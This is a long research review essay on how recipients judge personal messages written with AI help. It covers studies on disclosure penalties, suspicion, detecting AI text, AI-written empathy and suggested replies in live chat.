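*Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. People who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who said nothing, which gives senders a reason not to disclose it. The full paper, *The transparency dilemma*, covers supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds, and the pattern held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

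The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. This is hard to reconcile with other studies in which grammar help was harmless. One possible reason is that people don't usually announce a spellcheck, so saying that AI "only proofread" a message may raise a suspicion that the reader didn't have before.

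Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust in terms of legitimacy, the sense that someone is behaving in a way that others accept as proper. Readers expect human effort in writing, and admitting to AI use draws attention to its absence. The theory implies that the penalty should shrink as norms change, though Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether it will. They found that the penalty was smaller among people who like new technology and think AI is accurate, but it did not disappear.

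Staying silent is also risky, because trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use. Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosure may therefore be the better policy. The ranking alone doesn't show this, since a sender who stays silent may never get caught. If, to use invented numbers, admitting AI use lowers trust by 1 point and exposure lowers it by 1.5, the expected loss from silence is 1.5 multiplied by the chance of exposure. That is less than 1 whenever the chance is below two-thirds, so someone who cares only about reputation would disclose only if exposure were likely. Sahebi and colleagues worry about this incentive and call it a disclosure paradox, because their participants rated disclosure of AI use as important (5.40 out of 7) but rated JT lower when they learned he had used AI. The calculation also leaves out John's friend, who might reasonably want to know.

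Senders also tend to misjudge how much disclosure counts against them. Sahebi and colleagues asked participants how they would view a text if they saw a disclosure that AI had helped with it. The average answer was 4.17 on a scale where 4 meant neither more negatively nor more positively, but participants rated JT less generously. In the congratulation email experiment, people judged their own AI use less harshly than their supervisor's.

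*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers were more likely than writers to think disclosing AI use was necessary. Both groups thought it more necessary when AI had done more of the writing. When the writer's use of AI was less intentional, readers thought disclosure more necessary, but writers thought it less necessary. Someone who lets an assistant finish a condolence message out of habit may therefore see little need to mention it, even though the recipient is especially likely to think they should.

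### From colleagues to friends and partners

Schilke and Reimann's experiments are mostly about work, where a professor or an analyst has a role with fairly public standards. Friends have no employer's policy to break, and couples can set their own rules. In the experiments, a third party revealed the AI use, sometimes with the help of detection software. A wife is more likely to find out for herself, by picking up a shared tablet or noticing a word her husband never uses. The work experiments can't show whether that hurts more or less than hearing it from someone else.

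The penalty for disclosing AI help may not always affect behaviour. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,637 people played a trust game with strangers for real money. Player A decides how many points to send to player B, the points triple, and B decides how many to give back. Before A decides, B writes a message to win A's trust, and half of the writers had an AI tool that suggested how to continue the text. In the first experiment, A sent roughly as many points whether the message carried a notice of AI help, a notice that B wrote alone, or no notice. In the second, A sent slightly more points in response to messages that people wrote alone, but disclosure made no difference.

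The trust game measures real behaviour with money at stake, which the vignettes do not. But it is a single transaction between people who will never meet, and the writers kept control of the text. Purcell and colleagues limit their claim to trust based on reasoning about a partner's likely conduct, and note that trust based on emotion matters more in close relationships. A player judging whether B will return the money can set aside how B wrote the message, but Anna can't do that so easily with Roberta's card, because what matters about a card is whether the sender meant it.

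Evidence about actual couples is mostly anecdotal. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) analyses online accounts of AI in romantic messages, in which negative reactions to disclosure far outnumber positive ones. One person wrote of feeling "tricked and betrayed". An exception was a woman who was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but found that it helped them start some difficult conversations and took it as a sign that he cared. People who don't mind a partner's ChatGPT message have little reason to post about it, so the real balance is probably less negative than these accounts suggest.

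Interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) produced nearly the opposite result. Most participants saw another person's use of AI for communication as a sign of real effort to build or keep a relationship, and only a few saw it as insincere or a shortcut. One participant, Kelly, was so touched to discover that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her that she nearly cried.

All of these interviewees used AI for such advice themselves, which must have made them more tolerant. But the effort account could also explain why they differed from the participants in the experiments. Taylor used AI for something that a friend could have done alone, so participants inferred less effort. Kelly's mother consulted an AI on top of everything else she was doing to get closer to her daughter, so Kelly inferred more. Couples who use AI together seem to avoid the question of disclosure. In one of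 the online accounts, a woman and her boyfriend who kept having the same argument about chores asked ChatGPT, in voice mode, to translate each side to the other, so neither had anything to disclose.

Friends and partners probably also judge a message more harshly when they learn that an AI wrote it, but how much more harshly will depend on how secure the relationship already is. Claessens and colleagues found the harshest judgments for the kinds of messages that partners send each other, and Liu, Kang and Wei found the effect with an imagined close friend.

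### What a label adds to the message

The size of a disclosure penalty depends on what the labelled message is compared with. Khadpe and colleagues compared John's labelled apology with one that carried no label. Sahebi and colleagues compared JT's AI text with a text they told participants he had written without AI. The second comparison can make the penalty look bigger, because people rate a message more highly when they know a human wrote it. When participants learned that Roberta had written Anna's card herself, its authenticity rating rose from 3.83 to 4.35. The ChatGPT card's rating fell by 1.70 points, so nearly a quarter of the gap that opened between the two cards came from the rise in Roberta's rating. Some readers in Nakano and colleagues' study also thought better of an author after learning that AI had written 0% of the text.

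Most label experiments also hold the text fixed, which isolates the effect of knowing that an AI wrote it. Outside the experiment, though, the alternative to an AI-written apology is whatever the sender would have written, which might have been clumsier and more specific, or might never have been sent. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) recommends labeling texts to study the effect of disclosure, and using AI-altered texts without a label to study what AI does to a text. A study of the first kind could find a large penalty even if a study of the second kind found none.

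Some participants don't take in even a plain statement that AI wrote a message. When Sahebi and colleagues asked who wrote JT's text, 22% of the people who had just been told that AI alone wrote it answered incorrectly, compared with 4% of those told that JT wrote it himself. Sahebi and colleagues excluded the people who answered incorrectly from their main analysis, and got the same results when they included them.

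Real messages seldom come with a statement that AI wrote them, so Zhu and Molnar added a more realistic comparison to their experiments. According to the University of Michigan, they told some participants that AI had definitely written a message and others that a person had, but gave one group no information about its origin.

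## Experiments that leave recipients to guess

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 adults in the United States to imagine an email from someone called Alex. Alex was a close friend saying thank you, a stranger applying to be their nanny, a stranger applying for a job as a data analyst, or a colleague commenting on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, each about 230 words long. The researchers did not mention AI in the recruitment notice or the instructions, to see whether participants would think of it unprompted.

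After the email, three of the four groups read a short description of AI chatbots and then a statement about this message. The human group read that Alex had written every word without a chatbot. The AI group read that Alex had generated the whole message and changed nothing. The uncertain group read that either could be true and that they had no way of knowing which. The fourth group read neither the description nor a statement and rated Alex right after the email.

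Everyone rated Alex from 1 to 7 on ten traits, including sincerity, authenticity, intelligence and thoughtfulness. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale on which 0 is the average for everyone who read the same email and 1 is roughly one standard deviation above it. A negative score means a worse impression than average, though not necessarily a bad one.

| Group | What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
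|---|---|---|
| Human | Alex wrote all of it | 0.39 |
| No information | Nothing | 0.43 |
| Uncertain | Either Alex or a chatbot wrote all of it | 0.13 |
| AI | A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The difference between the human and AI groups was d = 1.69, somewhat larger than the 1.3 for John's apology. This may be because John's message was labeled as written with AI help only in parts, whereas Alex had contributed only a prompt. One participant in the AI group wrote, "I would find Alex to be lazy and insincere."

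People who had no information rated Alex as highly as people who knew that Alex had written the email. The groups, of about 160 people each, were large enough to detect a modest difference, and the plausible range for the difference runs from 0.14 in favour of the no-information group to 0.08 in favour of the group that knew. People did rate Roberta's hospital card higher when they knew that a person had written it, but they rated the same card twice and so had a reason to change their answer.

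The uncertain group knew no more about Alex's email than the no-information group did. The description of chatbots had only brought AI to mind, yet the uncertain group rated Alex lower (d = 0.51). Molnar and other colleagues found something similar in May 2021, when they asked Americans to judge people who dined indoors or visited crowded bars during the pandemic. Participants who knew nothing about a person's vaccination status judged the behaviour to be as low-risk as participants who knew the person was vaccinated did. They became much more critical once the researchers prompted them to consider vaccination.

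### Turning impressions into a probability

Zhu and Molnar used the four averages to estimate how likely the uncertain group thought it was that AI had written the email. They assumed that a reader who doesn't know averages the two possible impressions, giving more weight to the likelier one:

I_U = p_H × I_H + p_AI × I_AI

Here I_U is the impression under uncertainty, I_H and I_AI are the impressions of a sender who certainly wrote the message and of one who certainly used AI, and p_H and p_AI are the probabilities the reader gives to each, which add up to 1. The averages in the table supply all three impressions, so the only unknown is p_AI:

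p_AI = (I_U − I_H) / (I_AI − I_H) = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) = 0.26 / 1.33 ≈ 0.195

With unrounded averages the figure is 19.4%, so people who had just read that the email could be entirely AI-written rated Alex as if there were about a one-in-five chance that it was. The published range for the gap between the human and uncertain groups gives estimates from about 10% to 29%. The figure varied little between scenarios: 18.4% for the friend's thank-you, 23.8% for the nanny, 14.3% for the cover letter and 20.2% for the colleague. Applying the formula to the wording of participants' first impressions gave a lower figure, 13.6%.

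The same calculation for the no-information group gives (0.43 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39), or about −3%. A probability can't be negative, so this is best read as zero, and the upper end of the margin of error is about 6%.

It is less clear that 19% is too trusting than the paper's title suggests. Zhu and Molnar call the uncertain group's impressions overly positive, and note that 46% of their participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But a reader judging one email needs to know the share of messages written with AI, not the share of people who use it. Participants had used AI this way on an average of 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16%, and presumably sent plenty of unaided messages on those days too. By that measure, 19% is quite high for an everyday message. It could still be too low for a long, polished email, since people probably use AI more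 for those. The cover letter, which seems the most obvious candidate for AI help, got the lowest figure of the four. The no-information group's zero is too low by either measure.

Evidence is also mixed on how much people think others use AI. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed on average that 42% of Americans, and 34% of the people close to them, had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message. Zhu and Molnar consider this an underestimate, because a larger share of their own sample had done so in two weeks alone. However, people who take online surveys for money may use AI more than most, and in YouGov's poll, which asked only about writing emails, the figure was a fifth of US adults. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports a study with nearly the opposite result, in which people heavily overestimated how much others rely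 on AI compared with themselves. For personal messages, the lower guess for friends and relatives is probably the more useful finding, because theirs are the apologies that matter most to us.

The formula also assumes that readers average these impressions, and Zhu and Molnar doubt that they always do. Wrongly accusing a friend of using AI is a worse mistake than believing one who did use it, so people may give senders the benefit of the doubt. A reader could think there was a 40% chance that Alex used AI and still treat Alex as though it were 19%. People may also prefer not to believe that their friends use AI to thank them. Or they may never have admired a message and later learned that a chatbot wrote it, which could teach them more than reading about chatbots does.

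### Texts, a dating profile and perceived effort

The emails in this experiment were long, and two of the four were job applications. Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment with 654 new participants, partly to see whether people had grown more suspicious as they got used to chatbots. The new scenarios included text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, a detailed dating profile and a social media post about a summer internship (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*). People who had no information about the source again rated the sender as highly as people who knew that a human had written the text.

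This time participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how accurately the text reflected the sender's true feelings. All three estimates fell when participants knew that AI had written the message. Once the analysis allowed for the ratings of mental effort and accuracy, knowing about the AI made no further difference to participants' impressions.

That supports both main explanations for the penalty, that readers think the sender made too little effort and that they doubt the words are the sender's own. It can't prove either, because the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting, and someone who has just decided that a sender is lazy may mark down everything else as well. A proper test would change one thing at a time, for instance by comparing a sender who spent an evening correcting a chatbot's drafts with one who spent as long writing alone.

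In *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was...*, Molnar reports that people who used AI at least every other day were no more sceptical than anyone else when they didn't know whether a message was AI-written, although he and Zhu had expected people who often send such messages to be quicker to suspect others. When they knew a sender had used AI, they penalised the sender slightly less than other people did. Molnar told Dolan that people who can't or don't want to use AI may therefore be at a disadvantage, because heavy users come across as more articulate without anyone suspecting they used AI.

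The risk of being found out is low for a single message from someone the reader barely knows, but it adds up for someone who uses AI regularly. If each AI-written message to a partner had a 3% chance of being detected (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of fifty would be detected is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%.

### How suspicion spreads

An older line of research found that suspicion can do a lot of damage once it starts. Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues showed people the profiles of Airbnb hosts in three experiments in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and asked how trustworthy the hosts seemed. Participants distrusted hosts whose profiles they thought AI had written, but only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. The researchers named this the replicant effect. (Replicants are the artificial people in the film *Blade Runner*, who are hard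 to tell from real ones.)

One plausible reason is that using AI reveals something about a particular host only if some other hosts don't use it. When some profiles are AI-written and others aren't, a reader may wonder why this host didn't make the effort that others did. Personal messages today are a similar mix, so this evidence suggests that readers will distrust the ones they suspect AI wrote.

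Recent experiments suggest that the distrust also carries over to messages that give no sign of AI. *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (roughly, "Why do recipients feel less sincerity in an apology written with AI?"; Lee, 2026) describes two preregistered experiments by Cao and Li, published in October 2026 as *The sequential replicant effect in interpersonal sincerity*. In one, 546 people played an instructor on an education platform receiving a student's apology. In the other, 561 played a teacher receiving a thank-you letter. Most participants were Chinese university students aged 18 to 24.

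The messages came with a clear cue that AI had been involved, an ambiguous cue or no cue. Cues made the messages seem less sincere, and clear cues did so more than ambiguous ones. The cue accounted for about 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings for apologies and 9% for thanks. If the three groups were of equal size, the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated groups was roughly 0.9 standard deviations for apologies and 0.7 for thanks.

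Some participants had also first watched a 90-second video about AI in everyday conversation. They were more likely to suspect that AI had written the next message they read, even though it contained no cue, and the more they suspected this, the less sincere they found the message. In the gratitude experiment, suspicion also made them less inclined to return the thanks. Cao and Li call this the sequential replicant effect, because a reader who has AI in mind then doubts messages that people may have written.

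Suspicion may depend less on what people know about AI than on whether it comes to mind as they read. That would explain why Americans who read an email written by ChatGPT suspected nothing, while Chinese students doubted a message without any sign of AI. Nothing prompted Zhu and Molnar's no-information group to think of AI. Their uncertain group read a paragraph about chatbots and became somewhat more critical, as did Cao and Li's participants after watching a video. Frequent AI users know what a chatbot can do, but apparently don't think of it when a friend texts to apologise.

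The setting probably matters. Cao and Li's participants judged messages from students, and Molnar says that in education, vigilance about AI can turn into paranoia. He and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes, such as grades or hiring, make people more suspicious, and whether a bad personal experience does. People may need a stronger trigger than a video to suspect a message from a friend. The carry-over in Cao and Li's experiments was from one message to the next within a single session, so it could be gone the following day.

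In a close relationship, the most likely trigger for doubt is learning that an earlier message came from a chatbot. If a short video about strangers' habits is enough to make people doubt the next message, a wife who finds her husband's anniversary letter in his ChatGPT history will surely read his later letters differently, including the ones he writes himself. No experiment here has tested this. If it is true, counting only the trust he loses on the day she finds out will understate what he stands to lose.

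### Whether recipients can tell

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested whether people could tell human from AI text in strangers' dating profiles from OkCupid, host profiles from Airbnb and freelancer profiles from Guru.com. Participants were right 50–52% of the time, about what they would get by guessing, according to Route Fifty's *People can only tell if AI wrote something 50% of the time* (2023).

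Readers tended to agree with each other because they relied on the same misleading cues. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, though AI text contains all of these. By selecting for these cues, the researchers could pick out AI-written profiles that readers judged to be human more often than profiles written by people. The same cues make a message feel personal, so an AI-written apology that begins "I'm so sorry I missed Mum's birthday" could easily pass as human-written.

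These models were much weaker than today's, but readers have also seen far more AI writing since. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to sort 300 non-fiction articles into human-written and AI-written. Annotators who often used AI for writing did very well without any training. The majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one of the 300 articles and beat most of the detection software tested, even on texts that a model had paraphrased to hide their origin. These annotators noticed words that chatbots overuse and judged how formal, original and clear the writing was.

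So frequent users can be excellent at spotting AI text, but those in Zhu and Molnar's experiments still didn't suspect any. The annotators knew to look for AI, whereas nobody had asked Alex's readers to. A friend who uses ChatGPT every day could probably recognise its style in an apology if it occurred to them to look for it.

Even then, the task is harder with a personal message than with an article. A forty-word apology offers far fewer clues, and the recipient has no panel of four other experts to consult. The sender may also have rewritten half of it, and Zhu and Molnar note that mixtures of human and AI text are especially difficult to detect. But a recipient who knows the sender can compare the message with years of earlier ones, which the annotators could not do because they were reading strangers' writing. The recipient might notice, for example, semicolons in a text from a brother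 who never uses them.

### Suspicion of people who wrote every word

A suspicious reader will also be wrong about some people who used no AI. How often depends on the reader's skill and on how common AI-written messages are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI wrote 10 out of every 100 personal messages and that a reader classifies 80% of both kinds correctly. The reader will catch 8 of the AI messages but will also suspect 18 of the 90 that people wrote themselves, so more than two-thirds of the suspicions would be unfounded. At the 52% accuracy found in the 2023 study, the reader would suspect about 48 messages, of which AI wrote about 5. Under these conditions, it is sensible to give friends the benefit of the doubt.

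Wrongful suspicion hurts honest senders even when nobody voices it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, merely raising the possibility of AI use lowered the average impression of Alex from 0.43 to 0.13, and a sender who had written the email personally would have lost just as much as one who hadn't. If readers came to think AI use was as likely as not, by the formula they would rate every such email halfway between 0.39 and −0.94, at about −0.28. An honest writer would then lose about 0.7 points because other people use AI. Secret AI users would still be rated much better than if their readers knew.

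*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2025) reports three online experiments in which participants read profiles of fictional freelance writers. They said whether they suspected each writer of using AI, how good the writing was and whether they would hire the person. When participants suspected a writer, they tended to rate the writing lower and were less likely to want to hire the person, whatever the writer's demographic group. The experiments found only partial support for the idea that readers suspect some groups more than others. Participants were deciding whether to hire strangers, so the results are a loose guide to what happens between friends, who know more about each other than a profile shows.

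Outside the laboratory, the clearest cases come from universities. Molnar points to a growing number of lawsuits by students whom colleges failed or expelled over suspected AI use, and says some instructors may mistake entirely human writing for AI. Hale (2026) reports in *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* that professional content creators also worry about their own work sounding artificial.

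In private life, people who write carefully and warmly are probably the most likely to be suspected of using AI. *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones. As costly signalling theory would predict, an insult remains credible, while a beautifully phrased condolence letter may make the recipient wonder who wrote it.

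Lee expects people to look for other signs of sincerity as a result, such as a memory that only the sender and recipient share, or a slightly clumsy sentence. Clumsiness is a poor sign, because a sender can ask a chatbot for it. A shared memory is better, since the sender has to remember it, though they can also put it in a prompt. Molnar recommends a phone call, a voicemail or a visit.

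## Experiments on AI-written comfort and intimacy

Most of the label experiments used a single AI-written text, so they could not show whether it was better or worse than what a person would have written. Psychologists who study emotional support have varied who wrote a comforting reply and, separately, who the reader thought wrote it.

### The writer and the supposed writer

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each participant got a reply written by a person or an AI, with a label, sometimes false, saying which had written it. Participants then rated how heard they felt, meaning how understood, validated and valued. AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied.

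Crossing the real writer with the supposed one gives four combinations, and each has a counterpart in personal messages.

| | Reader thinks a person wrote it | Reader thinks an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | An ordinary letter | An honest writer under suspicion |
| **An AI wrote it** | Undetected ghostwriting | Ghostwriting that the sender admits or the reader discovers |

With true labels, the two effects roughly cancelled out. People felt as heard by an AI they knew was an AI as by a person they knew was a person, according to the account of the experiment in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

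*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* used the same crossed design with answers to medical questions on an online forum. Chatbot answers averaged 3.25 for empathy and doctors' answers 2.60 (d = 0.56). Readers also gave higher ratings to answers they thought a doctor had written, by about the same amount whether the text came from a doctor or a chatbot. The highest ratings therefore went to chatbot answers that readers attributed to a doctor, which corresponds to undetected ghostwriting. This gives a sender who cares only about how a message is received a reason to use AI and not disclose it.

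How far AI-written replies outscore human ones depends on who wrote the human replies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht first compared ChatGPT's replies with those of five undergraduate research assistants. ChatGPT led by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in two studies, even though participants knew which replies it had written. In a third study, the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from members of the public whose replies had been picked for quality, and the lead shrank to about 0.2 points. A close friend may write worse than a crisis responder but knows far more about the person in distress, and none of the human writers in these studies had that knowledge.

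### What people want from a human reply

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply and only the stated author changed, so that the quality of the text would not affect the comparison. In the basic version, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while they were led to believe that either an AI or another participant was writing a reply. Those who thought a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings.

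The effect was modest. In the first study d was 0.34, about a quarter of the figure for John's apology. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the study with a newer model and 272 participants and found a d of 0.47. The replies credited to AI still averaged more than 8 out of 10 for empathy, so labelling a comforting reply as AI-written makes it somewhat less comforting, but most of the comfort remains.

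Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that stressed either understanding a feeling, sharing it or caring about the person. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated the understanding replies almost the same whether they were labelled as written by AI or by a person, but preferred the sharing and caring replies when they thought a person had written them. This makes sense because readers can check a description of their situation against what they know, whoever wrote it, whereas "My heart aches for you" is only worth something if the writer feels it. Condolences, love letters and apologies consist largely of sentences like that, which may be part of why people object to AI in them so much more than in practical messages.

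Many participants were also willing to wait for a human reply instead of getting an AI reply immediately. They expected a person to understand them better, care more and leave them feeling less lonely. Those who took the AI reply mostly wanted speed or were curious. Some people chose to wait for a person to read what they had written, even though they would get no reply.

Wenger and colleagues found a weaker preference for human replies when no wait was involved. Participants imagined painful events, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, and each time picked a reply from a deck of cards marked "human" or one marked "AI". They chose the human deck 57% of the time in the first study, 58% in the second and 62% in the third, where 50% would mean no preference. But when they did pick AI replies, they rated them higher than the human ones.

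The participants also thought that more effort had gone into the AI replies, by 0.6 points on a five-point scale in the first study. This is compatible with the effort theories, which concern a different party's effort. Wenger and colleagues asked about the effort of whoever replied, and a long, attentive answer looks like hard work even when a machine produced it. When a friend uses ChatGPT, the recipient judges how hard the friend worked, and usually concludes that the friend made less effort. Perceived effort was also more strongly associated with empathy in human replies. In the second study, an extra point of effort was associated with a full extra point of empathy for human replies and about 0.6 for AI replies.

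These ratings come from people who had asked for an AI reply, and that seems to matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared support from sources people wanted with support from sources they didn't, and found that AI had an advantage only among people who had chosen it. Getting AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Someone whose friend sends an AI-written condolence has not chosen AI support either, so the high ratings from willing users are a poor guide to how the recipient would feel on finding out.

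### Closeness between strangers

*10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026 as *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*) found that labelling a match as a person or an AI made no significant difference to how close people felt to the match or to their interest in love, friendship or sex with them. Adults in Germany and Canada answered ten questions from a well-known set that psychologists use to make strangers feel close, then read the answers of a supposed perfect match. The researchers described the match as either another person or an AI, but an early version of ChatGPT had written all the answers. Among the 307 people in the analysis, how much they liked the answers predicted both closeness and interest.

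People who thought a person had written the answers gave them an average liking rating of 5.39, against 5.09 from people who thought an AI had. By a calculation from the published averages, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. This difference complicates the main result, because that analysis held liking constant. If the AI label makes people like the answers less, and liking them less makes people feel less close, then comparing only people who liked the answers equally removes the effect the experiment was looking for.

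Without that adjustment, closeness averaged 4.11 for the human label and 3.85 for the AI label on a seven-point scale, and intimate interest averaged 3.17 and 3.00 on a five-point scale. Both differences have a d of about 0.16 and are still not statistically significant, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to almost 0.4, a range that includes Rubin and colleagues' 0.34. Szczuka and colleagues also excluded 192 of the 543 people they recruited for wrongly identifying their match as human or AI, so the result comes from people who noticed the label and believed it.

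A similar experiment did find an effect. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 students in Germany trade answers to personal questions with a same-sex partner who seemed to be online. An AI or another student had written the partner's answers beforehand. On questions about things like treasured memories, students who thought they were talking to a person felt closer to the AI (4.48 on a nine-point scale) than to the real student (3.85), apparently because the AI's answers were more self-revealing. Telling students that their partner was an AI lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, averaged across AI-written and student-written answers. It also shortened the students' own answers from about 198 words to 182.

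That drop is an effect size of about d = 0.25. The two experiments therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both point to a small loss of closeness, but the loss was statistically significant in only one.

The AI label lowered ratings of the dating match far less than ratings of John, which fell by more than a standard deviation, partly because participants had no history with the match and were owed nothing by it. An AI that answers ten questions about itself hasn't skipped any work or broken a promise, and its answers don't raise doubts about an old friendship. Szczuka and colleagues suggest that people can also enjoy a text they know to be artificial, much as an audience enjoys a play. John's friend can't treat his apology that way, because he needs to decide whether to trust John again. Participants in the dating study also learned that their match was an AI, not that a man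 who fancied them had let an AI write his profile. The result is therefore weak evidence that people wouldn't mind a ghostwritten love letter or a date who uses an app that supplies lines to send.

### When a friend sends the words

Nearly all of these experiments are limited because they present either the AI as the one replying or the human writer as a stranger. In ghostwriting, the message comes from someone the recipient knows. Finding out that this person used ChatGPT tells the recipient something about them, while finding out that a chatbot replied tells the recipient that no person was involved.

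Rubin and colleagues found that the more participants believed AI had helped the human writer of a reply, the less empathy and support they found in it. Participants suspected this help without anyone suggesting it to them. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns in the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that if people come to assume AI wrote every message, perceived sincerity and emotional connection may begin to disappear.

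It is uncertain, though, whether suspicion made replies seem cold or replies that seemed cold made people suspect AI. Zhao looked for the same pattern and found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), and her sample was much smaller than the original 725. She wonders whether people are also becoming more tolerant of others who get help from AI.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* can test cause because the researchers assigned what readers were told about the source. About 350 people in each of three groups read medical advice attributed to a human, an AI or a human working with AI. The advice seemed more empathic when attributed to a human alone than to an AI (d = 0.27), and the gap was practically the same when it was attributed to a human with AI (d = 0.26). However, readers were not told how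 much the AI had contributed, which mattered a good deal in the label experiments, and the results may not apply to messages from friends because the readers had never met the doctor.

Help from AI can improve the wording of a message. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes a study in which volunteers on a mental health platform got AI suggestions for their messages to people seeking support. Readers often rated the joint messages as more empathic than those the volunteers wrote alone. This probably carries over to personal messages. Someone who doesn't know what to say when a colleague's child dies may write a kinder note with AI's help, and may send a note when they otherwise wouldn't have.

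The gain could wear off with repetition. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* analysed 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones and found that 83–90% of the AI replies fitted a single template, a fixed order of moves such as validating a feeling and paraphrasing it. Human replies varied more. In most of the experiments above, participants judged only one or a few replies from each source, so the results would not show whether a wife might notice the pattern after her husband's fifth AI-written consoling text in a year.

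The size of the label effect is the finding least likely to carry over to messages between friends. The d of 0.34 measures how much less empathic a stranger's reply seems, whereas the much larger drops for John and Alex measure how much worse a supposed friend or acquaintance seems. The sharper reaction to sentences about sharing and caring probably does carry over, and may be stronger between friends. Besides the giver's effort, the Association for Psychological Science's overview gives another reason, which is that empathy between people builds a relationship in which each can ask the other for help later. An AI label therefore takes little away from a chatbot's reply to a stranger, which was never going to build such a relationship, but more from a friend's condolence, which was supposed to.

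The people who waited only to have a human read their words may be the most useful comparison for ghostwriting. Suppose John's friend writes to him about her father's death, and he pastes her message into ChatGPT and sends back its reply. If he read her message first, a human has read her words, even though ChatGPT wrote the reply. If he pasted it in unread, no human has read them, but the reply would look the same.

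## Experiments in live conversation

John's friend would probably answer his apology, and John would have to write back, but in most experiments with labels and ready-made messages the sender never has to respond. Other researchers have had two people talk in a chat window, given one or both of them AI help, and recorded what they did as well as what they thought of each other.

### Seven minutes with suggested replies

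Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, paired up 438 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each pair had to agree on the three best changes the site could make to how it handles unfairly rejected work. They chatted in an app built for the study, and conversations averaged 21 messages and just under seven minutes. Each participant was randomly assigned, independently of their partner, to chat with or without Google's smart replies, which are short suggested answers that users tap to send. Participants didn't know whether their partner had smart replies or which incoming messages were smart replies.

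People who had the suggestions used smart replies for 14.3% of their messages on average. Having them also raised the number of messages sent per minute by about 10%. Afterwards, 361 participants rated how cooperative, dominant and friendly (psychologists call this affiliation) their partner had been. They also guessed how often the partner had used smart replies, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

| Rating of the partner | When the partner really used more smart replies | When participants believed the partner used more |
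|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Higher | Lower |
| Friendly | Higher | Lower |
| Dominant | No clear change | Higher |

The middle column comes from a randomised comparison, with one complication. The researchers could decide who had the suggestions but not who tapped them, and people who like tapping may differ from people who don't. Hohenstein and colleagues therefore used a method called instrumental variables, which relies only on the part that chance decided:

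effect of use = (difference in ratings between partners with and without access) / (difference in their share of tapped messages)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that partners with access tapped 20% of their messages, partners without access tapped none, and the first group scored 2 points higher. The effect of going from no tapped messages to all tapped messages is then 2 / 0.20, or 10 points. This calculation works only if access affects the ratings through use alone, which is plausible here because the raters didn't know who had access.

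The estimated difference in cooperation between sending no messages by tapping a suggested reply and sending all of them that way was 15.66 points, apparently on the total of seven answers, each scored from 1 to 7. At the average rate of 14.3% tapped messages, the difference was about 2.2 points, or 0.3 per answer, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 0.6. Hohenstein and colleagues excluded six pairs who had tapped more than three quarters of their messages and so came closest to AI ghostwriting. The result therefore covers only light help.

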